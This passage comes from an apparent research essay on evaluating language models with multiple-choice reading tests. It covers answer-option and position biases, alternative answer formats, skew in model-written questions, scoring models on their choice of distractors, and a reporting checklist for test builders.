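Lee and Son argue that models can use shortcuts to score well on short lists, and that the fall in scores on long lists reveals those shortcuts. But the fall alone is no evidence of a shortcut, because longer lists give a model more chances to make a mistake, and its accuracy should fall steeply even if it uses no shortcuts. All five models did better than this simple prediction, probably because their errors were concentrated in a few difficult sentences.

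The positions of the answers the model chose are better evidence. With 100 options, HyperCLOVAX-Think picked from the first 20 places 71% of the time, though only about a fifth of the correct answers were there. Adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text to shorter lists lowered most models' scores much less, so the length of the prompt doesn't explain most of the fall.

The method suits spelling because correct sentences are easy to collect, but nobody could write 99 plausible wrong answers about a 320-word story. A researcher would have to borrow most of them from other passages, and a competent reader could dismiss those at once. Each borrowed option might attract a model with an answer-option bias, so the test would measure resistance to irrelevant wording more than reading.

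### Other answer formats

A test can also ask the model to select every option that applies. In the library example, the model would tick "borrow books", "use a computer" and "join a reading club", and the test would no longer need "all of the above". With four options and at least one tick required, there are 15 possible answers, so a random guess is right 6.7% of the time.

Asking a model to judge each option separately removes combined options but not other preferences. A model that favours cautious wording can still tick the cautious statements. Mistakes also add up across options, so a model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time gets all four right on only 81% of questions (0.95⁴). Giving credit for each option is more lenient, but a model that ticks nothing scores 75% on a four-option question with one correct option.

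Many existing questions would also need rewriting, because RACE questions ask for the best answer and some distractors are partly true. For example, Alice did say she couldn't afford the postage, so a reader asked to select every reason she gave would have to tick that distractor.

Test writers can also put the informative wording in numbered statements in the question and offer only options such as "i and iii", as the Swiss law questions in LEXam do. Models can't answer those questions from the options alone. In a reading test, however, a model without the passage could still read the statements and judge which sounded likely. The test would be just as easy to answer without reading the passage, but the options-only score would no longer show this.

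The most direct way to deal with answer-option bias is to remove the options, so that the model has no "all of the above" to choose. Chandak and colleagues (2025), cited by Balepur and colleagues, propose answer matching, in which the model writes its own answer and a second model judges whether it means the same as the correct one.

The drawback of removing the options is that marking again requires judgement. Deciding whether two answers match is similar to comparing questions in BenchMarker, where the best judge disagreed with people on 18% of items. Some questions also make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is true?". A model can still answer some questions without reading the passage, such as what Google is used for, so a free-answer test needs a no-passage condition too.

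### New regularities in model-written tests

Writing new questions avoids memorised answers, and language models can do this cheaply, but the questions they write have their own patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten language models to write reading questions about 30 BBC news articles, 16 per article. Every model distributed the correct answers unevenly across the letters A to D, and nearly all used D too rarely.

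The paper's two measures of unevenness imply that one letter was correct for about two-thirds of the questions written by DeepSeek-Reasoner. A model could score about 67% on them by always choosing that letter, without reading the article, the question or the options. The measures also imply that two letters together accounted for nearly four-fifths of the correct answers in Gemini 3 Pro's questions.

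The position of the correct answer seems to be partly settled before the model writes the options. Tang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal vectors for questions in school subjects, and it predicted the letter of the correct answer better than chance from the question alone. By altering those vectors in Llama 3.2 3B, they moved the correct answer from A to B in up to 22% of the questions tested. This sometimes damaged the question too. For example, the model listed oceans as answers to a question about islands.

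Asking models for a balanced distribution helped. On the reading questions, the distributions from DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro became almost even, while those from smaller models remained skewed. Shuffling the options after generation is simpler and works for any model, as long as the program rewords phrases such as "all of the above" and "A and B" where necessary.

Shuffling the options can't remove regularities in their wording. Tang and colleagues didn't measure whether the correct options were longer or more cautious than the distractors, or whether combined options were correct unusually often. Anyone who builds a model-written reading test should check for these patterns, because one model may write thousands of questions in the same style.

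### What wrong answers add

Accuracy counts all wrong answers the same, even though a model that always picks "A, B and C" when it is wrong has a different problem from one whose errors are spread evenly. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the probabilities that 189 language models gave to every option in 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks, including RACE and ReClor.

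Their statistical model extends one that psychologists use for human exams. In its basic form, the probability of option k for a language model with ability θ is

p(k) = exp(a(k)θ + c(k)) / sum of the same expression over all options

Here c(k) is how attractive the option is to a model of average ability, and a(k) is how much its appeal grows or shrinks as ability rises. Fei and colleagues added terms for each language model's preference for certain positions, its confidence and its behaviour when a question is too hard.

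Knowing which distractor a model picked gave roughly twice as much statistical information about its ability as knowing only whether it was right. Rankings based only on incorrect answers correlated at 0.94 with rankings based on all answers. For 48 models, the estimated abilities agreed more closely with a public leaderboard of human preferences (0.92) than raw accuracy did (0.87).

The useful quantity for answer-option bias is c(k). If "all of the above" had a high c(k) across many questions, even where it was wrong, that would suggest a general preference but not prove one, because the models saw the complete questions and the phrase may have been a plausible mistake in each. Inserting the phrase into questions where it is irrelevant would show whether the preference is general. Fei and colleagues didn't report results for combined options, but their data include RACE, so the comparison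 should be possible.

They also found that 41 selected questions could largely reproduce the model ranking from the full set (a Kendall correlation of 0.85). The questions for such a short test need to be chosen carefully, because a question that separates strong models from weak ones isn't necessarily a good test of reading. In Ovcharov's exam, the strongest models were the best at using the options, so selecting questions with large differences between models' scores could favour those that models can answer from the options.

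The method also has practical limits. It needs the probability of every option, which some companies provide only in part, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning. If a model reasons before answering, an evaluator can still count how often it picks each kind of wrong option.

### A reporting checklist for a passage-based test

Training a model with an added irrelevant option, or fine-tuning it to use "none of the above", changes the model and leaves the test as it was. Whoever publishes a score on a reading test can make it easier to interpret by reporting the following:

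1. Accuracy with everything visible, without the passage, and with the options alone, next to the chance level. Say whether the model had training on the incomplete versions.
2. Each answer to each question in all three conditions, so that others can calculate the overlap.
3. How often the model picks each letter, and what score that habit alone would earn. Averaging over several option orders is an alternative where the wording allows it.
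4. The number of combined and none-of-the-above options, how often each kind is correct, and how often the model picks it when it is correct and when it is wrong.
5. Accuracy after an irrelevant option replaces a distractor, separately for a combined option and for ordinary sentences.
6. Accuracy on a set of questions with edited passages, where the edit makes a different option correct.
7. For a filtered or rewritten test, the models that did the work, the number of questions removed, the options-only accuracy of models from other companies, and a human check that each question has exactly one correct answer.
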